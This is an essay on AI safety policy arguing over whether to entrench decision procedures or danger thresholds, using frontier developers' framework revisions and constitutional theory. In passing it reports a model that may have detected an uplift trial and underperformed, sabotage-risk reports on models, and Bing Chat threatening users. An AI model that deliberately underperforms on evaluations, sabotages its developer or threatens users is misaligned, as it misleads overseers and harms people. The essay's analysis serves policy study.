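# Entrenching Decision Procedures Rather Than Fixed Thresholds in AI Safety Policy

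## What does it mean to fix a procedure and leave a threshold open?

In AI safety policy, fixing a procedure means making it hard to change how a company decides whether an AI model is safe enough to build or release. Leaving the threshold open means that the level of danger at which the company must stop, or must add protection, stays easy to revise. The argument for combining the two is that companies and legislators have to write rules for the most capable models before anyone knows much about how dangerous those models will be or how to measure the danger. A requirement to test, explain and submit to outside review might stay useful longer than a specific number, which may look sensible today but silly in two years.

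These companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Before releasing a model, a frontier developer usually runs evaluations, structured tests of what the model can do or how it tends to behave. Safeguards are measures that keep a model's dangerous abilities from causing harm. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring for misuse, and securing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because someone who stole them could remove the refusals.

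A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counts twelve companies with such a policy. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. All twelve describe deployment safeguards, some form of accountability, and how the policy will change over time, so provisions for revision are more common than thresholds.

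### Thresholds and if-then commitments

A threshold is a stated level of capability, risk or computing power at which a further duty applies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from an industry body, sorts thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold counts the computing operations used to train a model, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of a harm, as aviation regulators do with catastrophic failures per flight hour. That would be the most direct measure, but AI has no comparable record of failures from which to estimate the numbers. Capability thresholds, the most common kind, fall between these two and are defined by something the model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. A few developers instead start from a catastrophic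 outcome and ask whether the model would uniquely enable someone to bring it about.

Most frameworks attach consequences to thresholds through if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to do so. In its example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (say, more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. Y requires the developer to deploy the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined attempt to extract such advice, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get the weights.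 A developer that can't do this should not deploy the model or even keep it.

The ideal test of whether a model has reached X would give novices the model and some basic equipment and see whether they produce the weapon, but nobody will run that experiment. Developers can approximate it with harmless laboratory tasks or, at much lower cost, with written questions. These tests are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that passes may still lack it. A cautious commitment therefore leaves a buffer by requiring safeguards once the tests suggest that the model is near X.

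This gives an if-then commitment at least three adjustable parts: the capability, the test used as a proxy for it, and the safeguard. Leaving the threshold open allows the capability and the test to change. Letting the safeguard change too is a separate choice, and arguably a riskier one, because a developer that can loosen the safeguard has no need to change the capability threshold. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Google DeepMind's first framework defined capability levels but let the company choose the matching safeguards case by case.

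People who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who doubt they will ever arrive can both agree to the format, because the doubters expect it to require little of them beyond the testing. The primer concedes, though, that many of the tests and safeguards in use could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning.

### What the companies agreed in Seoul

The closest thing AI companies have to a shared text is the set of voluntary commitments that sixteen of them made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and that four more have since joined. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to assess whether its models had breached them. The strongest promise in the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, is that, in the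 extreme case, a company will not build or release a model if it cannot keep the model's risks below its thresholds.

That limit can change, because each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate, and the preamble allows a company's approach to evolve if it publishes the change and its reasons. On a plain reading, a company could raise its threshold, explain why, and remain within the commitments. The Seoul text fixes the duty to explain, but it is voluntary, so compliance with even that duty depends on companies' concern for their reputations. The clause on outsiders is weaker still. Companies are to explain how, "if at all", external actors take part in assessing risk, so a company could comply by answering that they don't.

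At the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

### One concern, written two ways

The Seoul text contains both substantive and procedural commitments. A substantive commitment concerns the outcome, such as never deploying a model above a stated level of danger without stated safeguards. A procedural commitment concerns how the company reaches its decision. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the same distinction for regulation, where substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems and process rules limit how they do it. Its example is food law, where a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a mandatory nutrition label is a process rule.

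Take the worry that a model might help someone build a biological weapon. A rule-writer could put it either way:

- *Substantive:* no release of a model that scores above S on a given test unless safeguard Y is in place.
- *Procedural:* no release until the developer has evaluated the model for this risk, published its reasons for going ahead, and had an outsider review both.

Suppose a model scores well above S and the developer has not built Y. Under the substantive rule, releasing the model is a breach, and anyone who has seen the score can tell. Under the procedural rule, the developer may go ahead as long as it ran the evaluation, gave some reasons and let the reviewer write a report, even if that report is harshly critical.

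Suppose researchers find that the test was misleading and that models scoring far below S can give real help. The substantive rule lets those models through until somebody amends it. Under the procedural rule, the developer must evaluate its next model anyway, presumably with better tests, and publish reasons that a reviewer can check against the new finding. Unlike the substantive rule, the procedural rule doesn't depend on S being roughly right, but it does depend on the people who run it wanting to know the answer, or on someone else being able to make them care.

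Procedures and thresholds are harder to separate than the example suggests. Replacing "had an outsider review" with "obtained an outsider's approval" gives the outsider a veto. A drafter can also combine the two by adding a substantive floor, a minimum level of protection that no procedure may lower.

A procedural rule still needs a threshold to specify which models it covers. Casper and colleagues discuss a duty to register any system whose training exceeds a certain cost or amount of compute. They argue that if the threshold is badly set, some companies will do more paperwork than regulators intended, which is a negligible harm compared with the risks at stake. That seems right if the threshold is too low, but one that is too high could miss high-risk systems, and regulators would learn nothing about them from the procedure. The Frontier Model Forum points out that better algorithms may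 produce such systems with less compute than people expected.

### Degrees of entrenchment

Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than an ordinary decision. The idea comes from constitutional law, where rules can be entrenched to different degrees. *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* lists some methods: requiring a supermajority in parliament, a referendum, the election of a new parliament to adopt the amendment, or the involvement of a federation's member units. These methods differ in how long a change takes and how hard it is to get the necessary people to agree.

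AI safety rules can also be ranked, more roughly, by how hard they are to change. The easiest to change is a policy that management can rewrite. Executives who announce that outsiders will review every model can drop that commitment next quarter with some embarrassment. A policy is firmer if changing it requires the consent of another body, such as a board or a trust. (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the board approve changes "in consultation with" a separate trust, which is weaker than requiring the trust's consent.) Next is a contract, which gives the other party a right to object to a breach, though the two sides can also agree to drop a clause, perhaps without anyone else hearing of it. Above that is a statute, which takes a legislature to change and can have a regulator or a court enforce the duty. California's SB 53 is a statute, although it leaves large developers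 to define their own thresholds.

Procedures and thresholds can both sit anywhere on this ladder. A number in a statute is far more entrenched than a review process in a company's blog post. Someone who wants a procedure to last therefore has to take extra steps to protect it. This is easy to overlook, perhaps because the most familiar procedures, those of constitutions, tend to last. But even constitutional norms can be easy to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Constitutionalism* give the example of New Zealand, whose constitution consists almost wholly of statutes, and observe that ordinary legislation can change constitutional norms of that kind.

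The protection need not be legal. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, argue that scholars have focused too narrowly on formal amendment rules, because political actors also entrench their policies functionally, for instance by passing measures that strengthen their allies. Similarly, an AI company could find it hard to abandon a testing requirement that has a large team, a budget and customers waiting for the results, whatever the policy's amendment clause allows. Conversely, companies can easily ignore a statutory duty if no agency has the staff to check compliance.

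Entrenching everything would raise a problem that Suber (1999) describes for national constitutions in *Amendment*. A fundamental law becomes outdated if people cannot change it, but a passing majority can rewrite it if change is too easy. Fixing the procedure and leaving the threshold open is an attempt to avoid both problems by entrenching only the part that supposedly ages slowly. But if the company that runs the procedure can also move the threshold at will, it can follow every step and still approve any model it likes. The entrenched procedure should therefore also cover who may move the threshold and what they have to show first.

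### The three procedures

Three procedures come up most often in the proposals. Each closely resembles at least one of the fifteen regulatory goals that Casper and colleagues recommend to governments.

Mandatory evaluation is meant to ensure that something is known about the danger before the decision is made. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer may later find the document. A developer under commercial pressure can therefore have reasons to prefer not knowing about a danger, and a duty to test removes that option.

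A published rationale is a public statement of the reasons for a decision or for a change of rule. A company that reports a model's test score of 40 also has to explain why 40 is acceptable. Critics can then challenge its reasons, and anyone can compare them with the reasons it gives next time. The public version may leave out sensitive details, but Casper and colleagues would have authorities receive the full documents.

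In external review, people from outside the company assess its evidence and reasoning to catch errors and wishful thinking that insiders, who mostly want to ship the model, might miss or pass over. Casper and colleagues want the reviewer's report to cover access and methods as well as findings, which matters because a reviewer who saw little can't conclude much. External review is probably the least developed of the three procedures. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no standardised external audits of whether developers keep to their frameworks, and no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

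### Three tests

Whether any of this works is mostly an empirical matter, and three questions help to judge a given case.

Did the procedure survive when following it became burdensome, because a competitor was about to release something or a review was going to delay a launch? A procedure that has never been burdensome has not been tested yet. Version histories make this the easiest question to answer, but the comparison has to cover wording as well as headings, because a section called "external review" can stay in place while the duty inside it weakens from "will" to "may".

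An open threshold can move by design, but evidence found before the change should support it. A threshold that rises just as the company's next model is about to cross it, with no new study to justify the change, is suspicious. So is one that only loosens over several revisions, because honest learning should sometimes turn up reasons to tighten it.

A procedure can alter a decision by delaying a release, adding a safeguard or keeping a model back, and some cases look like this. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed capability thresholds, and applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. The evaluations plainly mattered, but those developers also had thresholds with safeguards attached, so the episode can't show what evaluation would have achieved without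 those thresholds.

The third question is the hardest to answer from outside. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found them so vague that it was difficult to predict what a company would decide or tell whether it had kept its commitments. A company that copied every leading practice among its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. An uneventful record does not answer the question either, because a developer that knows a test is coming may build the safeguard early, and then the test changes nothing. Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic as saying that its security and safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have protections ready in time for the models that would need them. A procedure that had no effect can leave the same public record as one that prompted safeguards a year earlier, and telling them apart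 takes evidence about budgets, staffing and plans that companies rarely publish.

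## Why do danger thresholds go out of date?

The case for leaving thresholds open depends on them going out of date quickly, and the record of the last few years mostly shows that they do. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By July 2026 it had issued eight revisions, six of which changed a danger threshold or the way the company tests for one. Many of the examples below come from Anthropic because it keeps a dated change log, which lets outsiders see when its thresholds changed and what reason the company gave. Other companies' thresholds may have changed at least as much.

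It is less clear that every change came from learning. Some came just as a threshold was about to cost somebody something.

### When compute stops tracking capability

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶, the same threshold President Biden used in a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked. Compute is a useful proxy for danger because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model.

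Better algorithms weaken the proxy by letting a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of a year in which algorithmic efficiency triples. At that rate, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. In the third year it would fall below the EU's threshold as well. A fixed threshold would then cover the first model with a dangerous ability but miss later models that needed fewer operations, perhaps from less careful developers. A slower rate of improvement would only delay this result.

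Computing used after the main training run is a further problem. Developers fine-tune models, connect them to tools and let them work on a problem for longer before answering. A legal count can include fine-tuning, as California's does, but the computing a model uses while answering isn't training. Even developers struggle to measure how much all this improves a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) called for a full round of testing whenever a model had grown fourfold in "effective compute" (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as extra operations), or had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic used a time period because it had no metric for the effect of those improvements.

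Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that a model's score can depend on the software around it and on how much computing it is allowed to use while it works. Their proposed trigger for hacking ability therefore specifies a budget of 100 million tokens (fragments of text). The same model could fall above or below a capability threshold depending on that budget, even though its training compute stays the same.

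The drafters of both laws expected the thresholds to become outdated. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend its figure as algorithms and hardware improve, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. But there may be no better number to choose, because no single threshold can exempt large models that turn out to be harmless while covering small ones that turn out to be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that a compute threshold is at best a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. A somewhat outdated threshold can still serve that purpose.

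### When the tests run out

Capability thresholds track danger more closely, but a developer needs tests to know whether a model has reached one. Tests saturate, meaning models score so well that the results no longer show how capable a model is.

Anthropic had trouble with measurement even before saturation began. The first version of its policy promised a buffer: tests would flag a model while it was still roughly a sixfold scale-up short of the dangerous capability. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict such a margin confidently (update log, Anthropic 2026). It had relied on observation and rough guesses instead. The revised policy dropped the number and asked for informal estimates. It also stopped specifying the tests in advance, partly because the best ones changed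 too often for the board to approve each one.

By February 2026 the biology tests had become inconclusive too. Explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. The results were therefore no longer strong evidence that the risk was low, but they didn't show that it was high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

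Anterola and colleagues collected figures that illustrate the problem. On one virology test, the best models scored about 52 percent, against about 22 percent for human experts. Anthropic also ran trials to measure how much a model's help improved people's performance on a relevant task, and had registered a twofold improvement in advance as the signal to watch for. Claude Opus 4 produced a 1.82-fold improvement and Claude Opus 4.5 a 1.97-fold one. Reviewers then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The samples were small and came without confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall could both be noise. The later model may also have detected the trial and given less help than it could. The threshold of 2 is therefore less precise than it looks, and it is hard to say whether 1.97 is meaningfully below it.

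The same thing happened to the threshold for AI research. In 2025 Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It planned to rule this out by testing models on an easier checkpoint, a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, which works only while models fail it. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In effect, the company did part of what crossing the threshold would have required without having to decide whether the model had crossed it.

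Another way to deal with a worn-out test is to put the burden of proof on the developer. Under version 2.1, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. In May 2025 it applied this rule to Claude Opus 4, treating the model as though it had crossed the lower of its two weapons thresholds. Such a rule keeps a threshold useful for a while after the tests stop giving clear answers, but some of the safeguards it requires may turn out to be unnecessary.

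### When the threat model changes

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what route, and which step AI would make easier. A danger threshold depends on the threat model's assumptions. If people come to think the danger lies at a different step, the threshold may apply to the wrong one, even if the tests for it work perfectly.

Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to replicate itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company demoted this to a checkpoint, which would prompt more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards but no longer require them automatically. According to the change log, Anthropic had picked the trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and now believed that the levels it had first considered didn't call for the stronger safeguards.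 The same revision added the threshold for AI research, reasoning that models able to speed up AI development could outpace everyone's ability to evaluate them.

In March 2025 Anthropic split that new threshold in two. A model that could automate an entry-level researcher's work now required security against non-state thieves, plus a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. A model that could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress required security against at least state-level thieves. Separating the two seems sensible, because a model that does a junior researcher's job could sabotage the company from inside, while a foreign government might want to steal one that greatly accelerates AI progress. The change log records the split but not whether the lower level had previously required more, so a reader has to compare the two full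 texts to find out whether any requirement was loosened.

The May 2026 change to the higher chemical and biological threshold is more awkward. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" capable teams cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic had acknowledged in April that, on a literal reading, "many models already" gave significant help. Anthropic argued that this reading didn't match the risks it was worried about, and said it would probably revise the text. Under the new wording, a model has to substitute for scarce, world-leading expertise that a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. This requires more capability than before but slightly less harm, since the threshold now covers events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

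Anthropic's explanation is plausible. "Significant help" describes a threshold poorly if a good search engine could arguably meet it, and the company had explained the problem with the phrase before changing it. Still, models had reached the threshold as originally worded but had not reached the revised one. Anthropic benefited from the change and also decided what the original wording was intended to mean.

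### When the words don't settle the case

A threshold can also fail because nobody can tell what would count as crossing it. Anthropic's rule on accelerating AI research has had three wordings in 2026 for this reason. Version 3.0, in February, referred to AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity is a much lower bar, because twice the input rarely gives twice the output. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant AI progress.

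That is demanding, by the company's own arithmetic. If compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The April wording measured the doubling against the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If progress without AI would have slowed to a threefold gain this year, but AI's contribution kept it at ninefold, this condition would be met, because a ninefold gain is two years of threefold progress in one. The July wording adds a second comparison, with the fastest sustained progress the company had seen before AI contributed much. If that was ninefold a year, progress would now have to reach 81-fold. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to catch the onset of runaway self-improvement, and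 that steady overall progress may simply continue. It conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The July wording also raised the threshold slightly by replacing a trend that "could lead to" still faster progress with one that "seems likely to" do so.

Other companies' thresholds are no clearer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored each criterion and others checked the scores for consistency. Eight of the twelve scored 10 percent or less for stating thresholds in numbers, and many relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying what counts as meaningful. None stated the risk it would accept as a probability combined with a severity, and none gave a measurable target for its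 safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

The scores cover the frameworks' text, so a company with good practices and a thin document does badly. They also can't detect a threshold that is precise but far too high. Even so, one contrast in the results bears directly on the choice between procedures and thresholds. A company that copied the best available practice on every point would score 75 percent for governance, which covers things like audit and oversight, but only 39 percent for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes thresholds. The SaferAI researchers suggest that good governance practices exist and companies haven't adopted them, whereas good ways of setting thresholds may not have been invented yet. (The median score for governance was 20 percent, so the typical company hadn't written down much of a procedure either.)

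Anterola and colleagues studied fewer companies in more depth. They compared the exact wording of three companies' thresholds and tried to convert each threshold into something an outsider could audit.

| Risk | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None since February 2026 | Enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Two levels, based on what the model can do |
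| Chemical and biological weapons | Two levels, for people with basic training and for expert teams | One level, for actors with low to medium resources | Two levels, for novices and for experts |
| AI research | Twice the expected rate of progress | Progress "substantially accelerating" | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for "several months" |

For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm and OpenAI's on the model's ability, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a risk in 2025 without settling on a threshold, then stopped listing them. These differences led to different requirements for two models in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two attempts out of ten, and OpenAI classified it as High, added safeguards and set up a restricted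 access program. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six attempts out of ten. None of Anthropic's thresholds required precautions in response, though the company was free to take them.

The lower weapons thresholds are worded similarly, although Anthropic has said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its version. For AI research, Anterola and colleagues found that the Anthropic and OpenAI thresholds could be equivalent. Anthropic's threshold is a year of progress at double speed, which adds twelve months of progress beyond the normal trend. OpenAI's is "several months" at five times the normal speed, and each of those months adds four extra months of progress. The two thresholds therefore match if "several months" means three, but if it means six, OpenAI's requires twice as much extra progress. The comparison also assumes that both companies measure from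 the same baseline, although one used 2018–2024 and the other used 2024 alone.

Their paper, dated July 20, 2026, quotes the April version of Anthropic's policy. By then Anthropic had already replaced both the higher weapons threshold and the AI research threshold that the paper compares.

### Learning or convenience?

A company might publish the same threshold revision because it has learned something or because it wants to avoid a cost. To judge which is more likely, an outsider can check when the company made the revision and whether it applied the old threshold's safeguards anyway.

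The October 2024 changes were fairly defensible. Anthropic reported its own shortfall and gave a specific limit of its methods as the reason, and none of its models needed the next level of safeguards at the time. But by dropping the sixfold buffer, the company ended a promise it was failing to keep.

xAI's record looks worse. As *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* recounts, its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final framework without them. A draft doesn't bind anyone, and xAI may have had good reasons, but it published none that would explain the change. Google DeepMind also loosened its wording in 2025. Its threshold for AI research had mentioned an acceleration of, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate, and the new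 version refers only to "historical rates". Without fixed dates, the baseline can creep up as progress speeds up, and the company might never observe a break in the trend. The SaferAI researchers found no change log that would let them tell adaptation from weakening.

Sometimes a company admits to both motives. Anthropic gave three reasons for its February 2026 rewrite: ambiguous evidence about capabilities, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of providing the safeguards required at higher levels on its own. It wrote that it was restructuring the policy before reaching those levels. The first reason is about knowledge and the last is about the burden of compliance, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each mattered. The timing is also uncomfortable, because two weeks earlier Anthropic had reported that it was finding it harder to rule out the entry-level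 researcher threshold. The current policy doesn't include that threshold, and its nearest equivalent is a model that could replace the company's entire research staff. However, a separate section on sabotage now covers part of the risk and applies to any model the company relies on heavily, so the change didn't only loosen the policy.

Safeguards can shift in the same way. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended its next security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It first put that standard into effect the same month. In its change log, Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the relevant dangers didn't depend much on theft, but it cited no new evidence. The argument may well be right, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when Anthropic didn't yet have to meet the standard.

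The hardest case is the July 2026 rewording of the AI research threshold, which took effect on July 8. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. The higher threshold therefore delayed the crossing by a few months at most. Those months could matter, because crossing the threshold makes outside review compulsory for any heavily redacted report on the models' risks. To know whether the rewording caused any delay, an outsider would need Anthropic's estimate, made before July 8, of how fast it would have progressed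 without AI, which the company has not published.

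## Why might a procedure last longer, and where does the argument fail?

Danger thresholds go out of date quickly, but it doesn't follow that procedures last. The argument that they do has three main steps, each of which is plausible but can fail. First, when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, it is sensible to require evidence but unwise to fix an outcome. Second, collecting the evidence gives people the knowledge they need to set good thresholds. Third, people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to investigate it, so the procedure keeps its support while the thresholds change.

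### Ignorance as a reason to act

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues argued for requiring evidence early, during a dispute about how much proof AI regulation needs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a safety bill, SB 1047, writing that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Seventeen authors had also argued that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues replied that limited understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, because a ban on the wrong thing gives up benefits and may not address the real danger. But they considered it a reason to go ahead with rules about process, since a duty to test and report produces the missing evidence and is usually a small burden if it turns out to be unnecessary.

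They also argue that the evidence won't arrive on its own. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing an account of what went wrong. Some harms are hard to study in a laboratory. Others give no warning, like the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which followed nine successful flights. A government that waits for evidence therefore depends mostly on companies to volunteer it.

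This is a good argument for adopting procedural rules early, but it doesn't show that anyone should make them hard to change. The case for entrenchment also assumes that people will more often try to change the procedure to escape it than to improve it. That seems likely for a duty to accept outside review, since a company that wants to drop its reviewer probably has a bad reason, but much less likely for a rule about which test to use.

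Ignorance also doesn't always count against fixing an outcome. Casper and colleagues call it a legitimate reason for delay, "but not necessarily decisive". If a mistaken limit would cost a few months of sales and the lack of one might lead to millions of deaths, a person who knew very little could reasonably want to set the limit before gathering the evidence.

The claim that procedures produce knowledge is strongest where mistakes are visible. Engineers learn how much margin a bridge needs partly from bridges that collapse. But reviewers who set a threshold for catastrophic misuse too leniently will see no catastrophe in most years, just as they would if they had set it well. Challenger is an awkward example for the claim because NASA held a formal readiness review before every launch, including Challenger's last, and each safe flight seemed to confirm that the reviewers had judged the risk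 correctly.

The fifteen duties that Casper and colleagues propose may attract broad agreement because they name no particular risk. People who worry about engineered pandemics and people who worry about discrimination can both use a developer's risk report. They consider the objection that such reports might lead to stricter rules or lawsuits, and answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people. They suggest it would be strange to protect a democratic society from information about what it consumes.

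That is a good defence of disclosure, but it also explains why agreement on procedure can be fragile. A developer that expects the evidence to go against it has nearly as much reason to oppose the test as the limit. Agreement should be easiest while nobody can predict the results. If so, the best time to entrench a procedure is early, although drafters know least then about which procedure works.

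### How general should the fixed part be?

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed something similar a year earlier, but divided the options into specific rules and general principles. A specific rule might require developers to follow a named protocol when they test for dangerous capabilities, while a general principle might be only that models should be safe and secure. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty. They can also become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but regulators have to spend more to enforce them.

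Their distinction cuts across the one between substance and procedure:

| | Specific | General |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | No release above a score of S without safeguard Y | Models should be safe and secure |
| **Procedure** | Test every model with a named protocol | Test every model with methods able to detect the danger |

The example of a rule that dates quickly is a testing protocol, which is a procedure, while the principle that adapts well concerns an outcome. This suggests that some of the durability people credit to procedures comes from generality, and that a very specific procedure may last no longer than a fixed threshold.

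Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with general principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build expertise. They think the rules should probably become more specific over time. This fits poorly with entrenchment, because if today's loose requirements are a stopgap until regulators learn enough to write better ones, locking them in could hinder that improvement.

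The recommendation also rests on seven stated assumptions, two of which are in tension. It assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but also that they are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. Both can be true, since it is often easier to criticise a plan than to write one. But a regulator that never gains the expertise would have to accept a developer's word that it had met the principle. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, so the developer shouldn't be the one making that judgement. They accept that anyone who disputes their assumptions might prefer more detailed rules from the start.

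### The constitutional version

American constitutional lawyers argued about procedure and substance long before people working on AI policy did. John Hart Ely, a law professor at Harvard, wanted to know how judges could apply the vaguer clauses of the US Constitution without imposing their own values. In *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review*, Ely (1978) argued that judges should keep the political process open and fair and let that process choose the values. The article was part of the work that became his book *Democracy and Distrust* (1980).

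Ely drew his evidence partly from the Constitution itself. Most of the text deals with procedure: who holds which power, how officials get their jobs, and how a court must treat someone before punishing them. Even clauses that look substantive often protect the process. The narrow definition of treason, for example, stops people in power from disabling their critics by calling disagreement treason. Ely found that the few attempts to freeze a value in the text were "ill-fated" and ended in repeal, either openly or through judges who pretended to interpret the words. The plainest case of open repeal is the ban on alcohol, which was added in 1919 and removed in 1933.

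This comes close to direct evidence that procedures outlast substantive rules, but it is one scholar's reading of one constitution. The result depends on how the reader classifies each clause, as procedural or substantive, and some are hard to classify. Ely conceded, for example, that the clause limiting state interference with contracts may have protected a substantive value.

He also argued that judges are well suited to policing procedure, because they are experts in it and stand outside politics. A party in power is a poor judge of whether the voting rules are fair. Similarly, an outside reviewer of an AI model usually knows less about it than the developer does but has less to gain from its release.

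Laurence Tribe replied to Ely in 1980 with *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories*. He pointed out that some of the Constitution's commitments are explicitly substantive, such as religious freedom and the abolition of slavery. More fundamentally, he argued that choosing a procedure already requires a view about substance. Ely wanted courts to step in when a majority mistreats a minority, but someone has to decide which defeats count as mistreatment. Burglars lose every vote on burglary law, yet few people think the process has failed them. To explain why burglars differ from a persecuted religious group, a judge needs a view about burglary and religion that can't be derived from a theory of fair voting.

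Ely partly anticipated this objection. In a footnote he allowed that people might call fair participation a value, and said that if so, it was the value the Constitution had pursued most successfully. He was defending his choice of fair participation, but also admitting that it was a choice of value.

The drafter of an AI safety procedure has to make similar choices. A duty to evaluate a model for severe risks before release depends on a view of which harms are severe and on treating release as the moment that matters. Without a standard for acceptable risk, reviewers can list dangers but have no basis for telling the developer to stop. A procedure can leave the threshold open, but somebody still has to say what the threshold should protect and how strongly.

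The analogy has another gap. Political procedures can correct bad decisions because the people they harm can vote the officials out. Ely saw that this fails for people without votes or allies, and thought the remedy was to tie their interests to those of people with power. He read *McCulloch v. Maryland*, the 1819 Supreme Court case, this way. Maryland could not single out banks it had not chartered and tax their operations, but it could tax the land of one such bank, the Bank of the United States, along with all other land in the state, because Maryland's own landowners would never put up with a ruinous tax.

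Most people whom an AI model might harm are in the bank's position. They have no vote in the company that builds it, and publishing the company's reasons informs them but gives them no power over the decision. So it may be a mistake to expect a company's procedures to last, or to correct its errors, merely because constitutional procedures have done so. Making the company pay for the harm would tie its interests more closely to those of the people it might harm.

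### Whom does a procedure favour?

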